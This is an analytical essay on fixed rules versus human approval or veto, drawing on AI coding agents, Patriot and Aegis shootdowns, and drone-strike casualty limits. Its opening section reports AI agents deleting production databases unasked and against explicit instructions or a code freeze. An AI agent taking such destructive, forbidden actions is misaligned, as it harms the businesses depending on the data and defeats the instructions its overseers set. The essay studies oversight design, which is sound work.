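# Fixed criteria or human judgment at the moment of action: the evidence from targeting, trading, content moderation and AI agents

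## The design choice and how its errors are counted

Machines now launch interceptor missiles, halt stock trading, take down posts and run commands on company servers. There are two basic ways to decide which of these actions may go ahead. A fixed criterion is a condition that someone writes down in advance and that determines whether an action is allowed, such as a ban on trades outside a given price band or on deleting live customer data. Live judgment is a decision that a person makes about one particular action when it is about to happen. Most real systems use both, and the mix largely determines which mistakes they make.

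A database deletion in 2026 illustrates the choice. On April 24 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, erased the production database (the live copy that customers depend on) of a small software company called PocketOS. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by issuing commands. The deletion took a single call to the cloud provider Railway and nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent it with a deletion command, which Railway's interface ran at once, as it would have for any script with a valid token. Nobody had asked for a deletion; the agent made it as a step toward fixing an unrelated problem. Railway later recovered the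 data.

With a fixed criterion, someone at PocketOS would have given the agent a token that reached only a test copy. The server would then have refused the call to delete the live volume, and nobody would have needed to hear about it. Under live judgment, the call waits until an engineer approves or rejects the deletion of volume 3d2c42fb. The engineer may know that this is the live database. On another day, the engineer may know that it is a stale copy that should have been deleted last month, which a token's fixed permissions cannot reflect.

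Live judgment takes the form of either approval, where nothing happens until a person says yes, or a veto, where the action happens unless a person stops it. These are usually called "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance without handling individual cases. Railway uses both approval and a veto. Its built-in agent requires approval, staging every destructive operation for the user to review before it takes effect. Its dashboard provided a veto by giving people 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) extended the same window to the interface that the PocketOS agent had used.

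Developers can also use model review, in which an AI model takes the person's place and judges each action against written criteria as the agent proposes it. The criteria are fixed, but the model still has to judge how they apply to a particular command.

A hard limit is a fixed criterion that nobody can override at the moment of action, while a soft warning is an alert that a person can dismiss. Writing a prohibition down does not make it a hard limit. The PocketOS agent reportedly deleted the company's entire database, although its instructions ruled out destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked for them (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). Nine months earlier, according to Fortune (2025), an agent from the company Replit wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, even though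 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing it, had declared a "code and action freeze". Neither prohibition stopped the command, so strictly speaking neither was a fixed criterion.

The question of who decides has three parts: who writes the criterion, who applies it, and when. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer points out in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) that a police officer who may ticket all and only those drivers who exceed 55 miles per hour measures the speed but does not choose the limit and cannot excuse anyone. An officer told instead to "ensure safe driving" makes nearly the whole decision at the roadside. In the PocketOS case, Railway's engineers had written the criterion (valid token, therefore run the command) long before, for scripts, and the server applied it instantly. How far the command could reach depended on the token, which was the broadest kind Railway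 issues, with access to the entire account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make clear which kind to pick and led most easily to one with more access than the work required. "When" also includes how long a person has to decide. An engineer with seven seconds exercises live judgment just as one with an hour does, but we should not expect the same results.

### Rules and standards

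Lawyers have long debated this choice as one between rules and standards. "No faster than 55" is a rule and "drive safely" is a standard. Kaplow's economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes them by whether the law gets its content before people act, as with a rule, or afterward, as with a standard. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to investigate and settle the cases beforehand, but less work to apply. Since a rule is written once and applied many times, the extra work is worthwhile where cases are frequent and alike.

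If a rule takes *W* more hours to write than a standard and saves *a* hours each time someone applies it, the rule saves time overall once the number of cases exceeds *W/a*. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a good deletion rule takes forty more hours to write and saves a reviewer two minutes per command. The rule makes up for the extra writing time after 1,200 commands. A busy agent issues that many quickly, but a choice that comes up once a year is too rare for a rule to save time.

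A judge applies a legal standard after the event, with the facts assembled and weeks to think, while the engineer at the prompt has to decide beforehand, based on whatever the screen shows. Live judgment is as flexible as a legal standard, but it lacks much of the information and time that make that flexibility useful.

The standard objection to rules is that they cover both too much and too little. In Schauer's example, a minimum driving age of sixteen keeps careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets reckless seventeen-year-olds drive. Similarly, a "no dogs" sign at a restaurant excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear. Kaplow answers that this objection confuses how detailed a law is with when its content is decided. A rule can be very detailed. The deletion rule, for example, could exempt test copies and volumes that nobody has opened for ninety days. Kaplow is right about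 this, but every exemption makes the rule more work to write, and Schauer notes that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can run into a circumstance nobody imagined.

On Schauer's account, a rule exists only to the extent that people follow it even where it gives the wrong answer. If the person on the spot may set it aside whenever it plainly misfires, that person is deciding case by case and using the text as a rule of thumb. Schauer treats this as a continuum, so an override that needs two signatures and a written reason sits somewhere in the middle. Adding an override to a hard limit lets the guide dog in, but it also gives some power to the person at the door, and whether that is wise depends on how often that person is wrong.

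### Missed harms and false alarms

A missed harm (a false negative) is a harmful action that someone or something let through. A false alarm (a false positive) is a harmless action that the check stopped. The reckless seventeen-year-old is a missed harm, and the careful fifteen-year-old is a false alarm. In air defense, "false alarm" also covers a harmless object that a crew or a computer treats as a threat, and the result can be far worse than a delay.

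Take N proposed actions, of which a share p is harmful. The check lets through a share m of the harmful ones, each at a cost Cm, and stops a share f of the harmless ones, each at a cost Cf. The expected cost of errors is then

N[p·m·Cm + (1−p)·f·Cf]

In an invented example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. A missed harm counts as 1,000 units of loss and a false alarm as 1.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped | Cost |
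|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 20% (4 actions) | 1% (about 100) | about 4,100 |
| Fresh reviewer | 10% (2 actions) | 0.5% (about 50) | about 2,050 |
| Same reviewer, tired | 85% (17 actions) | 0.5% (about 50) | about 17,050 |
| No check | 100% (20 actions) | 0% | 20,000 |
| Block everything | 0% | 100% (9,980) | 9,980 |

The fresh reviewer's errors cause half as much loss as the rule's, and the tired reviewer's cause four times as much. On these numbers, a tired reviewer is worse than blocking everything and not much better than having no check. If harmful actions arrive evenly, the rule does better once the reviewer is tired for more than about 14 percent of them. At two minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, so a reviewer could easily be tired for that share of the work.

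The ranking also depends on how much weight each type of error gets. Here a false alarm counts for almost nothing, so the ranking depends almost entirely on m. If a false alarm counted for more than roughly 260 units, even the tired reviewer would do better than the rule, because the rule stops twice as many harmless actions.

The error rates in the table are averages, so they don't show which kinds of harmful action a rule misses or how its miss rate can change over time. A rule that misses 20 percent of harmful actions may catch some kinds every time and never catch others. For example, a rule that blocks the database command DROP, which removes a table, but not TRUNCATE, which empties one, will allow TRUNCATE every time. This is a repeated error, the same mistake in every case that fits a faulty criterion. If agents begin to use TRUNCATE more often, the miss rate rises even though the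 rule hasn't changed. A rule can then become an outdated criterion, one that suited the conditions in which people wrote it but doesn't suit present ones. Railway's interface used such a criterion, "Run whatever carries a valid token", which worked well enough while the callers were scripts that engineers had written for a known purpose.

One advantage of repeated errors over a reviewer's occasional lapses is that a single repair removes them all. Railway changed its interface within days, and every later deletion through it got the 48-hour window.

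A person's errors vary with workload. Approval fatigue is the decline in care as requests for approval pile up, and users of coding agents, which may ask before each command, are an obvious group to check for it. An average miss rate of 30 percent could describe a reviewer who misses about that share of harmful actions all day, or one who catches nearly all of them early in the day and very few later. The difference matters because harmful actions may well come in bursts. Abdelwahab says that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent usually carries on and may do further damage trying to fix it. Requests and harmful actions would then peak together, when the reviewer is least attentive. Evaluating an arrangement therefore takes more than two error rates. It requires the arrangement's error profile, which is its mix of missed harms and false alarms, how they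 cluster, and what makes them more frequent.

### Automation bias

Even a rested reviewer is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, distinguishes errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Requiring human approval mainly risks errors of commission, while relying on a human veto mainly risks errors of omission. The driver who died in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in effect held a veto over everything the car did. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that he was watching a movie when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright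 sky.

Two of the causes that Romeo and Conti discuss affect the formula. People check less when checking is hard and when the machine is usually right. Because of the second cause, p and m are not independent. Suppose a better model cuts the harmful actions in the example from 20 to 10, and the reviewer, now used to clean proposals, goes from missing 10 percent of them to missing 30 percent. Missed harms then rise from two to three. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes the evidence on whether time pressure has an effect of its own as ambiguous.

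*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to an approval queue. It showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse-gas figures from company reports and asked whether a value suggested for each table was correct. Workers were told the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had written them and planted the errors. Workers caught 82 percent of slips such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required applying the reporting rules, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. On one table the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and only 21 percent accepted it. The same workers missed errors and raised false alarms, and did both much more often when a judgment took understanding rather than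 comparison. A reviewer asked to approve a deletion command that names its target only as 3d2c42fb faces the harder kind of judgment.

Half the workers also had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer. They let more wrong values through and threw out fewer right ones, so overall accuracy barely changed (68 percent with the extra step, 66 without). But the two designs are far from equal where a missed harm is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. A bonus for the best performers made no consistent difference. Every worker saw a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how many of these mistakes people would have made unaided.

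Studies of professionals have found larger effects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings from a made-up AI. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors with twenty hours of training in AI scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning when sound advice was available and 73.3 percent when the advice contained planted errors in half the cases.

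Neither result shows that the problem is specific to machines, since wrong advice from a respected colleague might do the same damage. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared AI and human advice in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public, similar in age and education, to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds to look. Each person answered, then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could switch. The public switched in 12.1 percent of trials after AI advice and 11.1 percent after human advice, and the cadets in 6.5 and 6.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. On the easier images, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting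 correct advice. This mistake, known as algorithm aversion, matters wherever a person may override a machine, as a judge may with a risk score.

These numbers are much smaller than the radiologists', probably in part because of the order of events. Kahn and colleagues had people commit to an answer before they saw any advice. When people approve a machine's proposal, they see the proposal first and may never form a separate view. Expertise also seems to matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four that did not had experts doing tasks that fitted their own work. The radiologists are an exception to this pattern. An engineer who approves an agent's commands is also an expert doing familiar work, which is some reason for optimism, though few experts in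 these experiments had to approve several hundred actions a day.

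## Air defence: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Unlike someone who approves a coding agent's commands all day, an air-defense crew may have nothing to shoot at for weeks and then have a minute to decide whether a symbol on a screen is a missile. Investigators have documented three wrong decisions of this kind in unusual detail. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Vincennes crew relied largely on their own judgment to identify the aircraft, while the Patriot crews relied on criteria that engineers had programmed in advance.

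### How a battery classifies a track

Radar operators call each object they follow a track. Its successive positions show its speed, altitude and heading, and whether it is climbing or diving. To decide what the object is, a crew or a computer combines this flight profile with any signals the object gives off and its response to an identification query. Kahn and colleagues' study of automation bias lists much the same inputs for Patriot and for Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that Patriot's software also uses where the object came from and whether it is following the airspace rules for friendly aircraft.

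The identification query, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), is a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of an answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly transponder may have failed or the missile battery may lack the right codes.

The criteria for the flight profile have to be ranges, because nobody knows exactly how an enemy missile will fly. Bode and Watts point out that narrow ranges exclude a missile that flies slightly slower than expected or comes in at an unusual angle. Widening the ranges means that some friendly aircraft will match too.

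### Patriot's two modes

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes what happens next in each of the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies the track and the operators add whatever they know from elsewhere, such as a report that friendly jets are returning. They check the target against the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when they may fire, and then an operator must authorize the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator halts it. In either mode, an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

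In semi-automatic mode, therefore, the operator must approve a launch, while in automatic mode the operator can only veto it. The difference matters most when the operator is slow, confused or looking at something else, because a semi-automatic battery then holds its fire and an automatic one shoots. Bode and Watts put the time available for a veto at a few seconds.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's designers had adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard tracked in a nuclear war would have been hostile, and a mistaken shot would have done little harm compared with a warhead. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where airliners and friendly jets also fly. When the Army fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode at all.

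That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when the Army used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to handle each step. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put the share at less than 9 percent, as Bode and Watts recount. By then the Army had drawn its own conclusion, and it went on to reduce its crews' training and experience. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information never reached the operators, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Patriot units went into Iraq with a culture of "trusting the system without question".

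### The Tornado

Late on March 22, 2003, a Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq was descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed on its screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It seemed to be heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the track, got no answer and fired.

The Patriot crew broke no rule. The track had met every criterion and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defense, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The criteria were "very broad" because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and should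 have reflected what Iraq was known to have. It also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft once the system had misclassified it. The software would have made the same error with any aircraft that descended toward that battery in the same way without a working transponder.

Identification failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had passed its check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A reply would have prevented the engagement. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could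 reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see which aircraft were flying in the wider area.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The board thought that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognizing false alarms. According to an account that Bode and Watts quote, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training approved the launch. With no outside information and no practice in doubting the display, the lieutenant could do little more than check the computer's answer against the criteria that had produced it.

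### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any further launch, so units put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". On April 2, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated several batteries, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode and the false track already met the firing criteria, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, and in Hawley's reconstruction the interceptor's own seeker, which takes over near the target, found the F/A-18 instead.

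The standby arrangement resembled approval, but nobody had to approve firing at that particular track. The order concerned the state of the launchers. In semi-automatic mode it would have been a harmless preparation, but in automatic mode it removed the only thing preventing a launch. The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or, Hawley suggests, forgot in the heat of the moment. The safeguard thus depended on a person under pressure remembering a setting at another site, days after the procedure had come into use.

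An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls that hindsight bias, and he doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

The Army later built a better way to give operators a second look before firing. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This gives commanders the pause they wanted in 2003 without treating a launcher's readiness as permission to fire.

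### Rare threats and frequent friends

Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two, or 18 percent, against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The Army's report listed 23 Iraqi launches, and the analyst Victoria Samson used that number to dispute the Army's claim of a perfect record (*Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) covers the dispute). The board counted only the nine missiles that threatened areas Patriot was assigned to defend. On that count, the system had no clear misses, and its errors were false alarms.

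Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the thirty days of the campaign, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missile attacks. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, which seems like an excellent error rate. The rate per opportunity was lower still. The Defense Science Board estimates that, with some 60 batteries operating, there were millions of occasions on which a Patriot unit could have observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure was likely to happen at some point.

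To see how such a small rate becomes 18 percent, let p be the share of flying objects that are enemy missiles, d the share of those missiles that the battery engages, and f the share of friendly flights that it engages by mistake. The share of all engagements that hit friends is

(1−p)·f / [(1−p)·f + p·d]

In Iraq, p was about 0.0002. With d at 100 percent and f at one in 20,500, the formula gives 2/11 as the share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft. Halving f would have reduced that share only to one in ten. Getting it below 1 percent would have required the system to make no more than one mistake in roughly 450,000 flights. If Iraq had instead fired 900 missiles at the defended areas, the same f would have meant two friendly aircraft in 902 engagements, or 0.2 percent.

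The same software can therefore be trustworthy in a heavy attack and dangerous in a light one, even if its accuracy stays the same. The Defense Science Board similarly says that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust it, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. In that sense, the criteria were outdated before the war began. Two shootdowns are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and many of the 41,000 flights may never have come near a Patriot unit. But even if we count all 23 Iraqi launches, there were almost 1,800 friendly flights for each one, so the conclusion would hold even if either count were far off.

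On March 25, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, another false alarm that is not counted in the two or the 11. The pilot was warned that a radar was targeting the aircraft and fired on the battery, apparently believing it was Iraqi.

### The Vincennes

In 1988, by contrast, the rules left much to the judgment of the Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers. He had to decide whether to fire on one aircraft, based on what his crew told him.

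The US Navy had recently loosened those rules. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's captain had watched the jet approach and decided not to engage. The attack made the Navy more concerned about failing to stop the next one, and it gave captains in the Persian Gulf more latitude to fire first.

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was in a skirmish with Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. The plane appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and sent warnings on military and civilian channels, which the airliner's pilot was probably not monitoring. When no reply came, the crew took this as a sign of hostile intent, though an airliner might easily have failed to reply too. Someone reported that the aircraft was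 descending, as if to attack. At 10:51 Rogers decided to fire.

The ship's system showed the aircraft climbing. The Pentagon's investigation, which Bode and Watts draw on, found that the officer responsible for air defense had not checked the report of a descent against the display. The confusion may have arisen because Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 now belonged to a Navy A-6 that was landing on an aircraft carrier. Rogers didn't know about the change. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen data for the A-6, which was descending.

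Accounts differ on how much the computer got right. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The Pentagon's investigators found that the system couldn't determine aircraft types and left that to human judgment. Both accounts agree that the system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, so a machine applying a rule against firing on climbing aircraft to the radar data would have spared Flight 655. But an attacking jet may also climb, and the rule would then have prevented the ship from firing on it.

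The frigate USS Sides was nearby and received the same data over a link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". The captain of the Vincennes saw the same track and fired. With live judgment, the outcome depended on which ship was in a gunfight. The investigators thought that stress had probably contributed significantly, and this was also the first combat operation of an Aegis cruiser. The crew of the Vincennes had four minutes, about four times as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, but still shot down an aircraft that was not a threat.

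### Two services, one kind of machine

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis because the systems are very similar but the Army and Navy use them very differently. Both systems can identify tracks automatically or leave identification to the crew, and both can either recommend a target and wait or fire unless someone intervenes. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because operators have very little time to respond to ballistic missiles. The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify an Aegis track, which they can do by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. It also teaches them that the equipment can fail.

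A 1991 Navy training manual says the IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning and advises getting friendly aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply arrives, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The manual thus replaces judgment with a fixed criterion when there is little time, and that criterion is close to the one that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

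In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second one. The strike group had been under attack by Houthi missiles and drones. The watch in the ship's combat information center had just changed, and the new operators didn't know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, so jets returning to their carrier appeared as unknown contacts. The crew mistook the two jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Navy investigation, as reported by The Washington Times (2025), found that the crew should have recognized the mistake from "multiple data points". According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), minutes passed without an order after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". Both airmen in the downed jet ejected and survived. The Navy's explanation,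 quoted by Janes, includes poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the naval term for subordinates speaking up when they think a decision is wrong.

The Tornado and the F/A-18 shot down by the Gettysburg were lost to much the same fault, a missing IFF reply that nobody knew was an equipment failure. The Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on its sailors, but neither had a reliable way to notice that an input had failed. We can't tell from these cases which service makes fewer mistakes, because investigators write hundreds of pages about a shootdown and very little about the many times a crew correctly held fire.

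### Is there time for approval?

Hawley thinks the job of supervising such a system is itself the problem. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study of the 2003 shootdowns, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens. They also get out of practice with a system they rarely operate by hand, and then have to take over in exactly the situations the software can't handle. Hawley concludes that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Better training would help, and he argues for much more of it, but after 35 years he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job.

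Defenders of automation can answer that missile defence often requires it. A ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can authorize a shot, and a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that had to approve each one. Hawley agrees that some defences clearly need to run almost by themselves, and says that operators who trust the automation too little are also a danger in such an attack.

A compromise that let the machine fire at missiles but required approval for aircraft would have saved neither jet in 2003. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and had reported a ballistic missile near the F/A-18, so neither engagement would have required approval. How much time a crew believes it has depends on the computer's classification of the object, which the crew needs time to check.

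The argument from speed is also weaker for some targets than for others. Waiting another minute would probably have saved the Tornado, but the same delay might have been fatal if the target had been a real ballistic missile. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, unless its controllers approved the particular shot. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles and says it effectively removed Patriot from combat. The restriction did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came, but the commanders who imposed it could not have counted on that.

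Requiring approval also raises the question of what a crew does when it can't get an answer. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. According to the Iranian commander responsible, the operator had been warned of incoming cruise missiles, tried to get authorization but couldn't get through, had about ten seconds to decide, and fired. The commander had an interest in making the error look understandable, but if his account is accurate, the operator was required to get approval and fired without it when communications failed. A hard limit that kept the launcher locked without approval would have prevented the shot, but it would also have left the battery defenseless against a real missile.

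The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over Patriot. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which require no last-minute action by the operator. The British board found that the Tornado might have taken a different route if whoever wrote the return procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were, and it recommended that planners and operators coordinate their use of airspace more closely. The officer who reviewed the board's findings also recommended an IFF check with a controller after every takeoff, which could have revealed the Tornado's failed transponder hours before anyone had to decide whether to shoot.

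## Civilian-casualty limits set before a strike: Pakistan and Gaza

A Patriot crew has about a minute to decide because a missile may be on its way. People planning an air strike on a house can often watch it for days and pick another night, so they have time to judge each strike when the moment comes. Armed forces still decide in advance how certain planners must be that no civilian will die, or how many civilian deaths they will accept, and an officer applies that limit to each strike. The United States tightened its limit for drone strikes in Pakistan in about 2011, and Israel loosened its limit for Gaza in October 2023. People approved the strikes before and after each change.

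### Predicting deaths and limiting them

The legal rule behind these limits is proportionality. An attack on a military target can be lawful even if it kills civilians, as long as the civilian harm the commander expects is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawfulness depends on what the commander knew before the strike, as the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) stresses in a reply to The Guardian, and not on its outcome. "Excessive" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, since nobody has set a numerical threshold for it.

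To make that comparison, a commander needs a forecast of civilian deaths. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) describes how American forces produce one for a drone strike. Intelligence staff first argue that the target matters and confirm where the person is. Software then estimates collateral damage from the type of munition, the terrain, how built-up the area is and how people usually move through it. Planners also consider whether the missile could set off other explosions. Finally, a lawyer checks the proposal against the rules of engagement and a "noncombatant casualty cutoff value", a number that depends partly on politics.

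A required level of certainty and a maximum number of expected deaths can lead to very different decisions about the same strike. Suppose six civilians live in a house, and planners think there is a 5 percent chance that they are all at home. If the strike would kill everyone inside, the expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 6, or 0.3. A limit of one expected death allows the strike, while a requirement of 99 percent certainty that no civilian will die forbids it. A limit of 20 allows the strike even if planners are certain that all six are at home.

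A fixed limit on civilian deaths also covers only half of proportionality, because it leaves out the military advantage. Twenty deaths might be excessive for a foot soldier but not for the commander of an army. A force can set a different limit for each rank, but each limit still treats all targets of that rank alike. Lowering the limit reduces missed harms, which are strikes that go ahead and kill civilians, but adds false alarms, which are strikes that the limit stops although they would have hurt no civilians.

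### The near-certainty standard in Pakistan

Under George W. Bush, American drone strikes had to meet a standard of "reasonable certainty", which tolerated some civilian deaths. In the early years, operators sometimes struck people for behaving like militants, such as young men doing jumping jacks at what looked like a training camp. In May 2013 Barack Obama announced a stricter policy for countries where the United States was not officially fighting a war. A strike now required a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, no feasible way to capture the target, and near certainty both that the target was the right person and that no civilian would die.

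"Near" has no numerical definition either, so a lot depended on who applied it. Commanders gave more weight to the collateral damage estimate, lawyers reviewed the plan, and policymakers had to give final approval.

Raman and colleagues tested whether this saved civilians. They used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's record of American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2002 to 2019, which draws on news reports and official statements. For deaths, they took the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates. The paper's text gives 351 strikes, but its table adds up to 430, the number the same researchers use in Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes*.

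They did not date the change to Obama's speech. Officials told them that the new standard had come into use 18 to 30 months earlier, which means between November 2010 and November 2011. A statistical search for the month when the trend in deaths broke most sharply pointed to July 2011, with a confidence interval from May to August. Splitting the paper's counts at both dates gives the following:

| Period | Strikes | Civilians killed | Civilians killed per strike | Others killed per strike |
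|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 | 5.4 |

A fall like this could simply continue an earlier improvement. To separate a sudden change from a gradual one, Raman and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which in simplified form fits the equation

y = α + β·C + f(t) + ε

Here y is the number of civilians killed in a month, t is the date, and C is 0 before July 2011 and 1 afterward. The term f(t) is a straight line whose slope can differ before and after that month, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β measures the sudden change in deaths in July 2011. If deaths had been falling steadily, the slope would account for the decline and β would be close to zero.

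Using the 22 months before and after the change, they estimated that civilian deaths fell by 12.6 a month, or about two per strike, and that the share of the dead who were combatants rose by 20 percentage points. They also simulated what would have happened if the later strikes had been as deadly to civilians as Obama's earlier ones, and from this estimated that the standard saved 320 lives.

These estimates are less reliable than they appear. The drop of 12.6 deaths a month is larger than the earlier average of 11.9, and adding 20 points to the earlier combatant share, which the paper puts at 82 percent, gives more than 100 percent. The p-value for the monthly drop is the probability of seeing a change at least this large by chance if nothing had changed. It is 0.032 on the more lenient calculation but 0.069 on the stricter one, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With a window of 48 months,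 the drop shrinks to 8.5 deaths and the stricter p-value rises to 0.144. These p-values are probably too low, because the researchers chose July 2011 partly by looking for the biggest break in the same data.

The other checks are more reassuring. The number of strikes per month, the number of combatants killed and the weather showed no sudden change in July 2011, which makes it less likely that something else changed at the same time. Leaving out the period between July 2011 and Obama's speech increased the estimated drop to about 15 deaths a month. But *Double Standards* also reports no sudden change in civilian deaths at the level of individual strikes, where the standard should have had its effect.

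### Other explanations for the fall

Fewer strikes would mean fewer deaths, but they can't explain why deaths per strike fell by about three-quarters after July 2011. The check on monthly strike numbers is weaker evidence. The paper's monthly averages cover only 104 months of an 18-year period, apparently leaving out months without strikes, so they would not reflect a long pause. Bennett-Jones (2015), writing for the Bureau, reports one such pause, when the US suspended strikes for several months while Pakistan's prime minister tried to negotiate with the Taliban.

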